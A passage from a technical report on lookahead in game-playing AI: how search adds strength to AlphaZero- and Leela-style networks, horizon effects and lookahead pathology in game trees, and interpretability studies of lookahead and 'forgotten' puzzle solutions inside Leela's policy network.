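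The compression loses something, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* measures on puzzles where an intermediate layer of Leela's policy network favors the right move but the final output doesn't. On these puzzles, the search used in Leela's training gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. If such a puzzle had come up in training, the network would have had to learn the solution, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek think these positions most likely never did. The full engine also finds the moves if it searches long enough.

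A mismatch between training and use may add to the loss. The training games contain positions that a searching player reaches, but a network that plays without search is weaker and reaches different ones. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) therefore continues the training with games that the network plays against itself without search, and rewards it for winning.

### Strength with and without the search

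The rating of 3,055 that Hobbhahn and Peigné cite for AlphaGo Zero without its tree search comes from a tournament that included several versions of AlphaGo. With the search and five seconds per move, the program reached 5,185. On this Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the bare network would win about one game in 200,000, but no one could check this figure by playing, and it depends on ratings linked through other programs. The bare network came close to the 3,144 rating of AlphaGo Fan, which used its own search to beat the European champion in 2015.

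*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026), a small project, found the same pattern over a wider range of settings. Its large network reached 1,658 points when it played the policy's top choice and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. The last tenfold increase in simulations added only 137 points, much less than the earlier ones. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the large one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 simulations, which is below the large network's 3,114 with 10,000, so ten times as many simulations didn't make up for the weaker policy and evaluator.

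*Beyond Search-Imitation* compares several types of chess network built to play without a search, but the label "searchless" can mislead. The transformer from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, with 270 million weights, estimates a value for each legal move and plays the move with the highest value, which this report counts as a search of depth 1 with a very good evaluator. A policy network such as *Chessformer* (2026), with 191 million weights, picks its move in a single pass. It was trained on data from Leela, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* treats it as the strongest network available to build on.

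The measured strength of these networks depends heavily on where they play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the DeepMind transformer a rating of 2,895 in blitz games on the website Lichess. It also cites ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both with search, from an engine rating list of April 2026. The two lists have different players and time limits, so the gaps between these ratings mean little. The 15-layer Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined reached 2,099 in Lichess blitz and 2,306 in faster games, with some randomness in its first five moves. Another Leela network, BT4, is reputed to play at grandmaster strength without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) adds that it won all five games against a human rated above 2,100, but a player well below grandmaster level could also do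 that.

### How shallow the tree can be

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which uses the same kind of search but with a learned model in place of the rules of the game. The model predicts the rewards, policies and values that will follow MuZero's actions. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), analyzed MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, 9×9 Go, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies.

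They first switched the search off in some of its roles. The scores below are medians across tasks, where 0 is a random policy and 100% is the full system.

| Use of the tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| none (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| only to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| both during training, none afterward | 90.3% |
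| during training and afterward | 100% |

Without search, the policy kept most of the full system's performance, as one would expect if training stores the results of search in the network. Searching after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

The researchers then limited the tree's depth during training to one, two, three or five steps, keeping the number of simulations the same. In most tasks the limit made little difference to the resulting policy. Even in Sokoban and Go, two steps were enough for reasonable performance, though deeper trees did better. In Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, deeper trees did worse. Unlike the two-move player, MuZero had an evaluator that estimates future reward, so even with a depth of 2 it could judge consequences far beyond the second step. Hamrick and colleagues also suspect that many popular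 test environments don't demand much reasoning.

These results are six years old and come from small searches, with at most 150 simulations per move in the baseline systems. The 2026 chess project measured search by simulations instead of depth, and tested it during play with the finished network. Going from no search to 100,000 simulations added almost 1,600 points. Chess, like Go, seems to be a game in which search still helps after training.

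Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the guided search with a breadth-first one, which examines all moves in order and does not use the policy. Performance fell sharply, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. Sokoban has five possible actions, so a breadth-first search of five simulations scores every first action once and picks the one with the highest value. This did substantially worse than following the policy without any search.

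Their explanation is that the evaluator had learned from situations the policy brings about, and made larger errors on those that follow from moves the policy would rarely choose. In the guarantee above, ε is the worst error in any state, so it can be large even if the evaluator is accurate in the states the system normally reaches. The prior in the selection formula therefore saves time and also keeps the search away from positions that the evaluator could wrongly rate as good.

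Search gave limited help in unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search with the perfect simulator raised scores, most of all for agents trained on few mazes. But the scores leveled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and fell when the number of simulations became very large.

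## When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

More search usually improves a program's choices, but Hamrick and colleagues' Minipacman agents did worse in unfamiliar mazes when the number of simulations became very large. Research on game programs in the 1970s and 1980s describes two ways lookahead can do harm. A program can delay a loss until it falls beyond the end of the search, then score the position as if it had avoided the loss. Errors in the program's evaluations can also grow as the search carries them back to the current move.

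### The horizon effect

Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives the standard example. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. A human player sees that the bishop is lost, because if it retreats to b3, another black pawn moves from c5 to c4 and traps it.

Suppose a program searches to a depth of 3 (White, Black, White) and then counts the pieces. If White retreats the bishop to b3 and Black plays the pawn to c4, the program finds that White loses the bishop for a pawn. It then tries pushing a pawn to e5 to attack a black knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, and White's third move is the bishop's retreat to b3. The search ends here, before Black can play c4. The program counts one lost pawn, which is better than a lost bishop, so it pushes the pawn. On the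 next turn the bishop is still threatened, and White is a pawn down.

The program now has to search again from the worse position. Friedel (2020) continues the example in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a history of early chess programs. White gives up a rook for a bishop, which again delays the loss of its own bishop past the third step. Berliner saw programs continue like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

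The program in the example already uses a quiescence search as a safeguard. Before it counts the pieces at the end of a line, it plays out all the captures until the position is quiet. Without this safeguard, a program with a depth of 1 would take a defended rook with its queen, because the search would end before the opponent took the queen. The safeguard does not help in the bishop example because the move to c4 is not a capture.

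Another remedy is selective extension, which searches some lines further than others. Richard Greenblatt's chess program of the 1960s searched each new principal variation two steps further, to check that the reason for preferring it still held. In the bishop example, this exposes the trick because the two extra steps include c4. The extension fails against threats that need two or more moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not solve the problem, because the same thing happens at the new horizon.

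Hans Berliner wanted the main search and the quiescence search to follow the same rules, with no fixed depth. His program, CAPS-II, considered so few moves per position (1.5 to 3 on average) that it could regularly search 10 steps deep, while the best programs of the day reached 5. It solved some problems with long solutions, but it missed others that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved, and it played poorly overall.

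Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which the program grabs a gain too early because it can only count what it gets before the search ends. In one of his endgames, White has a pawn close to promotion. Pushing it at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, which a search to a depth of 3 counts as a win of material. White is then left with a bishop and a knight, which make checkmate difficult to force. A slower bishop maneuver would have promoted the pawn without allowing the trade. Even a search to a depth of 5 would not find this plan, so Berliner attributed the mistake to the program's lack of knowledge that a pawn which cannot be stopped will still be there later.

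In 1992, Tony Marsland still called delaying moves "an unresolved defect of chess programs" in an encyclopedia article quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki. Faster computers have since solved most of the examples. In one of Friedel's test positions from 1983, Black can win easily by giving up a doomed rook. Many programs of the time instead sacrificed four pawns, one after another, to block the attacking bishop, and drew. Friedel reports that a simple engine running in a web browser now wins this position with a thousandth of a second per move. But a reader posted an endgame in a comment in which one side has far more material and still can't win, and claimed that most engines don't recognize the draw. If he is right, extra depth helps little there, because there is nothing more for the search to find.

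Berliner concluded that the program cannot account for anything its evaluator fails to detect at the end of a line. An evaluator that recognized a trapped bishop would have scored the position correctly at any depth. Training can produce such an evaluator if similar trapped bishops are common enough in the training games.

### A tree in which errors grow

The horizon effect hides a loss that a deeper search would find, but in lookahead pathology, searching deeper makes decisions worse. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of game trees in which deeper search makes decisions "more and more random". Beal published a similar analysis the same year, and Pearl followed in 1983.

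In this game, every position offers two moves and there are no draws. A position is won if the player to move can force a win, and otherwise it is lost. A position is therefore lost only if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent. If each position on one level of the tree is won with probability *p*, independently of the others, a position one level up is lost with probability $p^2$. The share of won positions is the same on both levels if $p = 1 - p^2$, which gives *p* = 0.618. With any other starting share, the shares on successive levels move further apart until nearly every choice is between two winning moves or two losing moves.

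The evaluator labels each position at the end of the search as won or lost, and each label is wrong with probability *e*. One level up, the search labels a position as won if it finds a move to a position labeled lost. There are three cases:

- Both next positions are won for the opponent (probability $p^2 = 0.382$). The position is lost, but a single wrong label makes it look won. This happens with probability $2e - e^2$.
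- One next position is lost for the opponent and the other is won (probability $2p(1-p) = 0.472$). The position is won, and the search gets it wrong if it mislabels the lost one and labels the other correctly, which has probability $e(1-e)$.
- Both are lost for the opponent (probability $(1-p)^2 = 0.146$). The search is wrong only if both labels are, with probability $e^2$.

Adding these up gives an error rate of

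$$2pe + (1 - 4p + 2p^2)\,e^2 \approx 1.24\,e - 0.71\,e^2.$$

For small *e*, one level of search thus makes the result 24% more likely to be wrong.

The same formula does not apply exactly to the next level, because the errors are no longer spread evenly. If *e* is 1%, the error rate one level up is 2.0% for lost positions and 0.8% for won ones. Writing *w* for the error rate among won positions and *l* for the rate among lost ones, each level changes them to

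$$w' = 0.764\,l\,(1-w) + 0.236\,l^2, \qquad l' = 2w - w^2.$$

Two levels multiply a small *w* or *l* by 2 × 0.764 = 1.53, or 1.24², so the average growth per level is still a factor of 1.24. Overall error rates for ten levels follow.

| Levels of search | Evaluator errs on 1% | Evaluator errs on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 16.0% |
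| 4 | 2.3% | 19.3% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 21.0% |
| 6 | 3.4% | 25.4% |
| 7 | 4.2% | 26.4% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 32.2% |
| 9 | 6.1% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 39.3% |

Labeling every position as won without looking at it would be wrong 38.2% of the time, and the 10% evaluator is wrong slightly more often than that after ten levels of search. Searching also leads to worse moves. If exactly one of two moves wins and the player breaks ties at random, she picks the wrong one with probability (*w* + *l*)/2. With the 1% evaluator, this probability is 1% if she labels the two next positions directly and 7.4% if she searches ten levels beyond them.

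The derivation assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate everywhere. Most evaluators are more accurate near the end of a game, which can help a deeper search. In this tree, the error rate where the search stops would have to fall by about 19% with each extra level for the deeper search to do no worse than the shallower one. In the game Pearl used, the obvious evaluator becomes much more accurate toward the end, but pathology still occurs.

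This is consistent with the guarantee for *h*-step lookahead, which limits how much a player can lose if her evaluator is off by at most ε in any state. A wrong label here mistakes a win for a loss or the reverse, so ε is as large as possible and stays that large at every search depth. Deeper search increases the number of positions with an error of that size, but the guarantee does not limit that number. Even where discounting lowers the guaranteed limit as depth increases, the actual loss can rise as long as it stays below the limit.

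### Why most real games escape

Deeper search has made chess programs very strong, so chess must differ from this tree. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) studied which properties of a game determine whether deeper search makes decisions worse. According to later work, they found that this pathology is worst when the branching factor is high and local similarity and granularity are low. Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007) had already varied the same three properties together in *Pathology in Minimax Searching* and found that each affected pathology in the same direction as in the 2010 study.

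The branching factor matters because a lost position looks won if the search mislabels even one of the positions after it, and more moves create more chances for that error. If every position has *b* moves, the growth per level in the derivation becomes $b(1-p)/p$, where *p* now solves $p = 1 - p^b$. The growth factor is 1.40 for three moves, 1.97 for ten and 2.6 for thirty. Based on branching factor alone, chess should be far more pathological than the two-move game.

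Local similarity is the degree to which nearby positions have similar values. The derivation treats these values as independent, so the winner can change with every move. In chess, by contrast, a player who is a queen ahead usually still is after any sensible move. At the other extreme from the derivation, suppose that no move ever changes who wins. The search then mislabels a won position only if it mislabels the positions after both moves, which happens once in 10,000 cases with the 1% evaluator. After two levels of search, the error rate falls from 1% to below 0.05%.

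Granularity is the number of different scores the evaluator can give. If it can give only two, every error turns a win into a loss or the reverse, whereas with many scores most errors are small and leave the order of the moves unchanged. However, repeatedly taking maximums and minimums narrows the range of scores in the tree, and if the evaluator can give only a few, the search ends up close to the two-valued case.

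In real games, some lines of play also end sooner than others. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* points out that the pathology disappears if positions throughout the tree have more than a certain probability of ending the game. Those positions need no evaluator, since the rules give their value. In the two-move game, the threshold is about 19% for small error rates, for the same reason as the break-even point above.

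Nau and colleagues tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the African board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They found pathological situations, where searching deeper leads to worse decisions, in all three domains and concluded that the phenomenon is more common than people had thought. Deeper search can therefore improve decisions in a game on average but worsen them in particular positions.

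### Pathology without an opponent

The 8-puzzle has only one player, so an opponent's replies do not cause the pathology there. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko et al., 2003) demonstrated pathology for a single agent on a small artificial tree. It occurred even when the estimates of the remaining cost were admissible (never too high) and consistent (never differing between neighboring states by more than the cost of the step between them).

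A woman walking to a station can turn left and arrive in 5 minutes, or turn right and arrive in 6. She has a rough estimate of the time remaining from any corner.

| | Left: true time remaining | Left: estimate | Right: true time remaining | Right: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after 1 minute | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| after 2 minutes | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

With one minute of lookahead, she compares 1 + 2 with 1 + 3 and correctly turns left. With two minutes, she compares 2 + 3 with 2 + 2 and turns right. Her estimates are admissible and consistent throughout. The second minute of lookahead made her estimate for the left route more accurate, but also higher than her estimate for the right route, which was still too low.

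Lookahead is pathological only when searching deeper makes decisions worse on average, and researchers disagree about which estimates prevent that. *Pathology in Single-Agent Search* (Luštrek, 2005) found that consistency is the most effective protection. According to *Thinking Too Much*, Sadikov and Bratko found that pessimistic estimates, the opposite of admissible ones, protect against pathology in the 8-puzzle. The same paper warns that little of this work carries over to finding paths on maps.

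The effect has practical consequences in path-finding. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) examined 1,000 problems on maps from commercial computer games, in which a character looks a limited distance ahead and estimates the rest. More than half of the problems showed pathology. The paper contrasts this with two-player games, where theorists had tried to explain why pathology appears in theory but not in practice.

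### Monte Carlo tree search

The derivation above assumes a search that takes maximums and minimums. AlphaZero averages its evaluations instead, which may let errors cancel out. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested whether averaging removes the pathology. They used UCT, the most common form of Monte Carlo tree search, which at each position follows the move with the highest value of

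$$\bar Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the move's average so far, *n* the number of visits to the position and $n_a$ the number of visits to the move. There is no learned policy in this formula, so a large *c* spreads the search over all moves almost evenly.

Researchers generated artificial games, each 50 moves deep, in which every position is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is losing, every move still loses. If she is winning, one randomly chosen move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0 every move keeps the win, and at 1 only one does. To build an evaluator, the researchers collected Stockfish's scores, without lookahead, for about 100,000 chess positions per sampling method. They then gave each won position in the artificial games a score drawn from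 those of won chess positions, and did the same for lost positions. They created 500 games per setting, ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 simulations, and compared how often it chose a correct first move with how often it did so at 10 simulations.

At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions for every branching factor, evaluator and value of *c* tested. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a large *c*, and at 0.5 it was almost absent. The effect also appeared in searches with maximums and minimums, mainly at rates of 0.7 and above. UCT showed few signs of it in Pearl's original game, but memory limits kept those trees small.

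Averaging can fail even with a perfect evaluator. A game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1 shows this when we count the searching player's winning positions at each level below the right move and below the wrong one.

| Steps after the move | Wins below the right move | Wins below the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
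| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% |

The difference halves with each step, while the number of positions doubles. If the search visits everything evenly, the deep levels dominate the average. Over all positions within ten steps, the averages differ by only half a percentage point, so the choice can depend on which positions the search happens to have visited on its last, partly filled level. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens if *c* is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$ for *N* simulations. For 100 simulations that is about 330, which is unrealistically high, but their experiments showed pathology at much lower values.

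To see whether chess resembles these games, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates for about 20,000 positions per sample, using 20-step Stockfish searches in place of the true results. Between 40 and 50% of positions had a rate above 0.9, and later in the game most rates were close to either 0 or 1. These estimates are probably too high because the method ignores draws, so a move that takes Stockfish's score from slightly above zero to slightly below counts as throwing away a win. The artificial games also keep the critical rate constant and give the evaluator independent errors, and they leave open whether the pathology appears in real applications. A good policy also protects AlphaZero's search by keeping it from spreading its visits evenly.

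### A learned evaluator in unfamiliar positions

A learned evaluator has some of the properties that prevent pathology. It outputs a number on a continuous scale, so its granularity is high. It rarely makes errors in familiar positions, and in games like chess, nearby positions tend to have similar values.

Unfamiliar positions weaken these protections. The break-even condition requires the evaluator to become more accurate with depth, but each extra step can take the search further from the positions covered in training, so accuracy may fall instead. Suppose, in the two-move game, that a network mislabels 1% of the positions it normally meets and 10% of the unfamiliar positions where a search would end. Its error rate is 1% when it judges directly, 14% after two levels of search, and 39% after ten. The effect would be smaller in real games, for the reasons above, but deeper search should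 still increase errors wherever accuracy falls quickly enough.

A network's errors are also unlikely to be independent. If it overrates one kind of position, it will probably overrate every example it meets, so averaging over many of them won't cancel the error. If only one of the available moves leads to such positions, the search will favor that move, and a more thorough search will favor it more strongly. This account fits the poor results of Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search and the fall in the Minipacman scores, but the researchers did not measure the evaluator's error at each depth, which is needed to distinguish pathology from other causes.

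Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting the quality of decisions against the amount of search before using such a system. For a learned evaluator, it is more informative to plot two curves, one for situations like those in training and one for situations unlike them. If the account here is right, the second curve should peak at a smaller amount of search and may turn downward while the first is still rising. When training has built lookahead into a network's own layers, there is no comparable setting for the amount of search. Training favors whatever depth worked well in the situations it covered, and the network may look just as far ahead in situations where a shorter lookahead, or none, would work better.

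## Lookahead inside a chess network's single pass

Leela's policy network, used alone, has no outer search, so any lookahead has to happen within its 15 layers. Three studies have looked for it there. This is easier in chess than it would be in language, because researchers know what lookahead has to compute and the network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. The network scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network also stores information about later moves in the vectors of the squares involved in those moves.

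The studies count the moves of both sides, so the player to move makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. Layer numbers run from 0 to 14.

### Puzzles that should need lookahead

A strong network can probably play many positions on heuristics alone, so Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where heuristics fall short. They started with about 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known principal variation. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the player's moves in that variation more than a low probability. They kept only puzzles that the large network solved and in which the small one expected the opponent's reply, so that there was a single line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn,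 and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

The researchers generated a few hundred altered boards for each puzzle as candidates for the second input in activation patching, adding or removing one pawn or moving one other piece. They kept alterations that pushed the large network's probability for the solution below 10% but barely changed the small network's output. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6. The researchers then patched activations from the altered board into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

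Jenner and colleagues measured the damage in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where *p* is the probability of the correct move. In the early layers the altered square matters, since the two boards differ nowhere else yet. In the last layers the first move's target square matters, since the output stage reads the move's score there. In between, the third move's target square becomes important. In the example this is h4, which White's rook will not reach until two moves later. Patching this square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%.

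### From the third move back to the first

Information on h4 can help the network choose the move to g6 only if something carries it to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the strongest of its 4,096 connections was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

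The researchers also found heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook would land on h4 on the third move, for example, they blocked attention to h4 in the rook heads from every square except the one the rook comes from. The network could still represent the rook's arrival but could no longer use these heads to work out what a rook on h4 would attack. Blocking attention in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same in the heads of other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect. This is the most direct sign that the network computes the consequences of a future move, although the heads probably serve simpler purposes too.

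The probe copies the form of an attention head. From the first move's target square $t_1$, it predicts the third move's target square $t_3$ with

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1} + c\big),$$

where $h_y$ is the vector of square *y*, training sets the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c*, and the softmax turns the scores of all squares into probabilities. A similar probe then finds the square the piece comes from. On puzzles held out from its training, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. On a copy of the network with random weights, it managed 15%.

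### Lookahead or a richer stock of patterns

These numbers depend on the choice of puzzles. The 92% applies to puzzles that the network solves and that have one forced line, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Their filter also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a piece offered there. In the other 17%, the effects are weaker and the comparison for L12H12 reverses, with the other 4,095 connections together mattering more than the one from the third move's square to the first's.

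Jenner and colleagues treat a puzzle that the small network misses as one that heuristics can't solve. But the large network has about 280 times as many weights, so it could store many more patterns, including "knight offer on g6 with a rook ready for h4". Matching that pattern would require information from h4, just as lookahead would. The cut in the piece heads is harder to explain this way, because matching a stored pattern doesn't obviously require working out what a piece would attack from a square it hasn't reached. Cruz, who extended the experiments, concedes that they can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

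Cruz sorted puzzles by which of their moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most for sacrifices in which the opponent captures the piece and the player then moves elsewhere. If all three moves land on one square, as in a series of captures, two heads in layer 11 respond more strongly. If the three target squares all differ, or if the third move captures the piece that made the second, no single head stands out. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in lines that don't.

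One regularity in Cruz's results suggests something more general than a set of specialized tools. Patching the fifth move's target square has a strong effect if the opponent captures on the third move's square and the player then moves elsewhere, but hardly any if the fifth move recaptures. The same ordering holds for the third move and, less clearly, the seventh. The network therefore seems to treat moves at different points in a line the same way, as a lookahead procedure would, although a few puzzle types don't fit this pattern.

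The signal weakens for moves further ahead. For lines of seven moves (four by the player, three by the opponent), Cruz had only about 2,200 puzzles, chosen by looser criteria. A probe for the seventh move did slightly better on the trained network than on a random one, and patching that move's square had a small but measurable effect in most puzzle types. "Up to seven moves" is therefore an upper limit in favorable positions, and the evidence for the third move is much stronger.

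Cruz's probes could read the opponent's moves from the network's activations, but patching the activations on those moves' squares had little effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the reply in these puzzles is often obvious, or because hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's move look worse. The latter would be expected in any lookahead, because the opponent's best reply limits the value of a move. But it also means that patching has not shown that the network tests its moves against the replies, which is the essential step in the two-move player's search.

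### A second line of play

The experiments on forced lines can't show whether the network compares several lines. Cruz therefore looked for puzzles in which the network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicts one particular continuation after each. Cruz also excluded puzzles with checkmates or overlapping squares. This left 609 of 4.06 million puzzles, and each published comparison uses between 36 and 111 puzzles.

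Patching the target square of one candidate move raised the odds of the other. This was almost inevitable, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so whatever one candidate loses goes to the rest. Patching the third move of one line often raised the odds of the other line's *first* move, which is more informative because it suggests that a candidate's score depends on where its own line leads. L12H12 processed the two lines separately, with no sign of information passing between them.

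If these results hold up, the network does a small amount of search. Comparing the candidates would need no separate mechanism, since the softmax at the output already favors the move with the highest score. But the evidence covers only two lines of three moves in a few hundred unusual positions, and Cruz estimates that half to two thirds of the puzzles weren't evenly balanced between the two moves.

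Cruz also built positions by hand in which two different first moves lead to checkmate on the third move. In one simple position, the network played neither, though L12H12 still attended weakly to the right squares. When Cruz changed the position to make the network's preferred rook moves less attractive, the network switched to the checkmating moves and L12H12 attended to those squares much more strongly.

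### What the network would play after each layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* traces such failures through the network. Its method extends a technique called the logit lens by removing everything the layers after a chosen one would add and passing the result to the network's normal output stage. This gives a full set of move probabilities for each layer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek played these truncated networks against one another in a tournament and also ran them as bots on Lichess.

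| Last layer in use | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| none (input only) | 351 | 545 |
| 0 | 609 | 631 |
| 5 | 993 | 815 |
| 10 | 1,082 | 860 |
| 11 | 1,117 | 946 |
| 12 | 1,356 | 1,205 |
| 13 | 1,670 | 1,482 |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 | 2,099 |

Layers 6 to 11 add little playing strength in the tournament, and layers 12 to 14 bring 60% of the total gain. The middle layers may still compute something useful, because the output stage was trained to read the last layer and may not be able to use information in the form it takes earlier. Jenner and colleagues' patching results place the third move's influence around layers 10 and 11, just before strength starts to climb. This would fit a network that works out consequences in those layers and converts them into a move afterward.

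The move rankings in the middle layers bear almost no relation to the final ranking, so the network does not steadily refine a rough answer. In one puzzle, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 with check, a white pawn takes it, and Black's rook gives checkmate on h6. The early layers favor captures. Layer 6 puts the knight move first with 27%, and layers 9 and 10 give nearly half the probability to a queen check that loses the queen. Layer 12 gives 52% to the rook move to h6, which is the third move of the principal variation. The paper interprets this as a general preference for putting the rook on the king's file. Information about the third move could also have reached the output without being marked as belonging to a later move. The knight move leads again in layer 13 with 49% and ends at 88%.

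### Forgotten puzzles

The paper calls a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move ranks first at some layer but not at the last. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek applied Jenner and colleagues' filters but selected forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. The full network also had to be able to continue the winning line after the first move, giving more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This produced 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in the other Leela networks they checked.

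In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, while in 68.3% the network instead plays a quiet move that neither captures nor gives check. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of them, and about half of these mates come on the third move. The network can represent a third move, so this is not the horizon effect, in which the decisive event lies beyond the end of the search.

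The correct move can lead at some layer without any lookahead. Early layers favor captures and checks, and the solutions are mostly captures and checks, so a crude rule will often find them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the one connection in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. L12H17 and L13H3, heads that Cruz had identified, showed a similar pattern.

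The paper concludes that lookahead operates normally and that something overrides its result, but its measurements of how often the solution needs lookahead support this only partly. The researchers tested the forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first at layer 13 and patching had detected lookahead. Cutting the L12H12 connection displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also cutting the matching connection in L13H3 raised this to 44.4%. Cutting the most-attended other connection in each head had this effect in 7.5%. The first two figures are lower bounds because information may also travel by other routes, and L13H3 seems to act as a partial backup for L12H12. Still, for more than half of these puzzles, the experiment does not show whether the intermediate answer came from lookahead or from a heuristic that happened to agree with it.

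### Steering against caution

To find out what replaces the solutions, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek used the handwritten scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, which measure things like the safety of a king or the threats against a player's pieces. For a term *c* and a layer with move probabilities $\pi$, they computed how much the layer's moves would change that term on average,

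$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move *m*. The early and middle layers favor moves that threaten the opponent. In the late layers the preference shifts toward protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tested whether this shift causes the forgetting. They computed the direction in activation space along which the full network's preference for a term rises fastest, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games, and added a multiple of it to the vectors of all squares,

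$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert_{\text{avg}}\,\hat v .$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength relative to the average length of the activations. The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly missed. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting. Random directions had much smaller effects.

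The result is good evidence that caution keeps the network from these solutions, but the same intervention also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover answers already present. Puzzles are selected for having a striking win, so pushing the network toward aggression will also improve its results for that reason. The researchers checked whether their terms were merely proxies for captures, checks and sacrifices. Terms that track those kinds of move generally did steer better, but three of the four safety terms worked better than this relation predicts.

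Steering at layer 2 toward moves that expose the opponent's king worked almost as well. In the forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, the correct move's probability was nearly the same as usual through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain arose in the final layer. Even early steering thus works mainly by weakening the final layer's effect.

### Which part proposes and which decides

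In AlphaZero, the policy proposes moves and the search chooses among them. Inside Leela's network, the order seems closer to the reverse. Early layers propose captures and checks, middle and late layers add information about where some moves lead, and the last layer weighs the result against general preferences about safe play. In the forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first in 44% of cases at the end of layer 13, in 63.4% after the attention part of layer 14, and, by definition, in none after that layer's MLP. The last attention step therefore helps find solutions that the MLP then discards.

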